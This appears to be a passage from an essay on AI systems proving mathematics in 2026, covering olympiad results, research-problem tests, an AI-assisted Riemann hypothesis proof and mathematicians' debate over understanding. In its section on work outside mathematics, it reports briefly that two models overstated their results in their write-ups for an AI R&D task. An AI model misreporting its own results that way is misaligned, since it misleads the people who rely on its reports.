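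The same doubt arose in 2022, when OpenAI's early Lean prover solved two problems adapted from the IMO. Both proofs relied on the Lean tactic `nlinarith`, according to the forum post *openai solves some formal math olympiad problems*. A commenter in the discussion *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* argued that this reflected existing methods for inequalities more than progress in AI, and that proving an IMO problem in combinatorics or number theory would be much more impressive. Language models have since solved such problems, most clearly on the full 2026 IMO paper.

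A correct proof is correct however the program found it, which answers the doubt if the question is only whether the problem is solved. A student loses no marks for trying ten dead ends first, and a mathematician can use a theorem whatever its origin. But how the program found the proof matters for predicting what it will do next, because a search that relies on many quick guesses will fail once there are too many possibilities. HAGeo, for example, solved almost all the easy problems in its larger test but few of the hardest.

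Blind search is a poor explanation for how machines find proofs in prose. If a proof has 20 steps and only two plausible options at each, there are just over a million possible routes. NVIDIA's 2026 system wrote 384 first attempts per problem, so with random choices it would have had about a 0.04% chance of finding the right route. To have an even chance, it would need to choose correctly about 73% of the time at each step. With five attempts instead of 384, it would need to choose correctly about 90% of the time.

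This calculation is too simple, because a reasoning model can also try ideas and drop them before it writes the final proof. But the number of ideas it can try is limited. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in Cline's test cost $3.23 for all six problems. At $30 per million output tokens, that buys at most 108,000 tokens, or about 18,000 per problem. That may be enough to explore a few dozen ideas, but far fewer than a million. A search in prose also has no engine or kernel to confirm which guess was right. The model must therefore make good choices most of the time, on problems from all four areas of the contest.

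Whether a model that chooses good steps in a proof has insight depends partly on how insight is defined. The model may choose well because it has absorbed the techniques in thousands of published solutions, and no clear test separates this from understanding them. A well-trained contestant does something similar with far fewer examples. Testing the model on problems that those techniques don't cover is more useful for predicting what it can do than settling the definition.

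### From contest problems to research

The people who choose an IMO problem already have a proof, and they know that it needs only school mathematics and that a strong student can find it in a few hours. Solvers can take advantage of this, for instance by abandoning an approach that starts to need advanced theory. A research problem may be false, badly stated or beyond every known method, and nobody can tell the solver in advance whether it is.

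First Proof, a test run by mathematicians, uses problems from research. For the second batch, in June 2026, ten mathematicians each supplied a question they had answered but not yet published. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the organisers themselves ran four publicly available systems, which had no human help, and 30 mathematicians vetted the answers.

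The best system, from a team at ETH Zurich, combined ChatGPT with a "council" of other models that it could consult when stuck. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that it scored six or seven out of ten. The graders accepted proofs with small, easily repaired flaws, and some answers were borderline. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro without the council solved four or five.

None of the four systems solved the remaining three problems. According to Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team, the systems sometimes lacked one more unexpected idea, and sometimes had the right approach but could not work out all the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. She also criticized the lack of citations. Several answers to Problem 2 copied phrases and notation from an earlier paper without mentioning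 it. On another problem, a system succeeded with a strategy the problem's authors had considered and found too tedious. Wide knowledge of the literature and the capacity for long, dull calculations therefore explain part of the score.

Like IMO problems, these problems had already been solved. Moalla and colleagues tested h1 on both solved and open problems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved all six IMO problems and 78 of 100 statements from the Formal Conjectures collection that mathematicians had already settled informally. It also settled eight of the 236 statements that the collection marked as open.

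One of the eight is about colouring whole numbers with two colours. Let *W*(*k*) be the smallest *N* such that every colouring of 1 to *N* contains *k* equally spaced numbers of the same colour. For *k* = 3, colouring 1 to 8 red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue leaves no three equally spaced numbers of the same colour, but every colouring of 1 to 9 contains three, so *W*(3) = 9. The model proved that *W*(*k*)/2ᵏ grows without limit as *k* increases. This is a variant of a problem by Erdős. The others include three conjectures about number sequences and two about networks.

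The drop from 78% to 3% probably has two causes. The model may have seen informal solutions to the settled problems during training, and those problems may also have been easier, which would be why mathematicians settled them first. The "open" label also isn't always reliable. The model found short disproofs of several statements because their Lean versions were wrong. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked an assumption.

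OpenAI attempted open problems on a much larger scale. In October 2026 it released results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computation per result was roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems the model had attempted. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

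Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so a large search for lucky examples cannot explain the results as a whole. One of the general proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a thin sliver of it, and the new proof ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took much more than three hours of computation, since OpenAI had not used its standard procedure.

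The Riemann hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

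Alpöge did much of the guiding. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarizes a *Quanta* article that describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model could do alone.

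| Test | Problems attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2026, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 |
| Formal Conjectures, already settled | 100 | 78 |
| First Proof, best system | 10 | 6 or 7 |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 |
| Formal Conjectures, marked open | 236 | 8 |

The rows differ in model, budget and standard of proof, so their percentages can't be compared exactly. Still, the success rate is much lower on problems that nobody had solved. But even a 6% success rate on thousands of open problems produces a lot of new mathematics.

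### Olympiad scores as forecasts

In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the IMO in 2032 or 2035, depending on how their predictions were combined. Language models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The results of late 2026 still surprised many forecasters, though some had surely adjusted their views about research by then.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI solved another, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that one more would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come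 in 2050.

The olympiad scores showed that language models were improving quickly at writing proofs, and a model that could not solve contest problems would have been unlikely to produce research mathematics. But the scores gave little indication of when research results would follow, partly because the maximum score is 42. Once several systems have full marks, their scores don't show which is strongest or how well each would do on harder problems.

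What a score shows about reasoning also depends on the kind of system that earned it. HAGeo reaches gold-medal level in geometry with rules that apply only to geometry, so its success is no reason to expect progress on prime numbers. A general language model that does well in every part of the contest uses methods that can apply elsewhere. The breadth of its success is therefore a better sign of research ability than the medal, though research problems are a better test than either.

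### Work outside mathematics

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested two models that had done very well on that year's IMO problems. The models had to invent a method for training AI, and their results were compared with those of a recent human method they had not seen. Both ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

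Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are harder to interpret. Such contamination can affect research tasks, as it does old contest problems.

A researcher can measure whether a training method works, so this task is less open-ended than writing an essay. But each measurement takes an expensive experiment, and somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. In an olympiad, the question is fixed and a reader can check a proposed proof in minutes. Lean gives feedback even faster. The Epoch AI result suggests that skill at fixed, quickly checked problems need not carry over to work where feedback is slow and the researcher partly chooses the question.

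In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Kai Williams imagines models that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. One plausible cause of the gap is that reinforcement learning depends on automatic scoring. No program can reliably score a business plan or a choice of research topic, because the consequences may take years to appear.

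The history of olympiad proofs is a reason to doubt that language models must always lag on tasks that programs can't score reliably. In spring 2025, when most models failed at the USAMO, writing proofs in prose seemed to be one of those tasks. Developers then found ways to grade such proofs automatically, and within 16 months language models had earned full marks on the IMO. If developers can build good enough graders for other kinds of work, progress there could be similarly fast.

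Mathematicians already agreed on what makes a proof correct, however, so developers had a clear standard for training their graders. For many open-ended tasks, experts disagree about what a good result is, or can only judge it much later. One study of one task is also too little to measure the gap, and Epoch AI's two models achieved some of the gain. The safest conclusion is that an IMO score is weak evidence of how well a model will do any task without a quick, reliable check, and that people who want to use a model for such a task should test it on that task.

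### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, Tao (2026) announced a declaration by himself and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that language models can solve important open problems. They object, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) ("25 Fields medallists jointly warn"), that AI companies treat such solutions as the goal, whereas mathematicians treat solving a problem as a tool for gaining understanding and a proxy for having gained it.

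Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for mathematical progress because the solution usually brought a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the work until it could enter a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will damage the conditions in which new ideas grow. They also point out that teachers set problems mainly to develop their students' abilities and have little need for the answers.

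A story that Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, tells about himself illustrates how useful an unsolved problem can be, although he did not sign the declaration. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and began to take differences:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

The last number is 3 × 2 × 1. He found by experiment that the differences for *n*th powers likewise settle eventually at *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. His attempt at the theorem failed, but he learned something from it he would not have learned from being told that the theorem was true.

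The objection also affects what a solution reveals about the solver. People can rarely produce a new proof without understanding the problem, so teachers reasonably take a proof as a sign of understanding. A program may be able to produce one in other ways, as the random points in geometry show. The Riemann proof raises the question in an extreme form. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof is correct, but mathematicians could not yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

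In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully absorbed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one person can completely take in. However, people wrote those arguments, and different experts could understand different parts, whereas no one can have read 17 million lines of Lean in the days after their release.

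M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, responds in the same publication that universities and journals have themselves rewarded output for decades, and that if the number of proved theorems is a poor measure of value, mathematicians should change their own incentives as well as criticize the companies. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes one such change, which is to give academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", similar to the credit people have received for proving open problems.

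The best answer to the medallists is that a machine's proof can be the start of understanding if people explain it. Most olympiad proofs in prose are already short enough for a student to learn from. People have begun to explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide for readers who know classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims in classical terms, without proving any of them.
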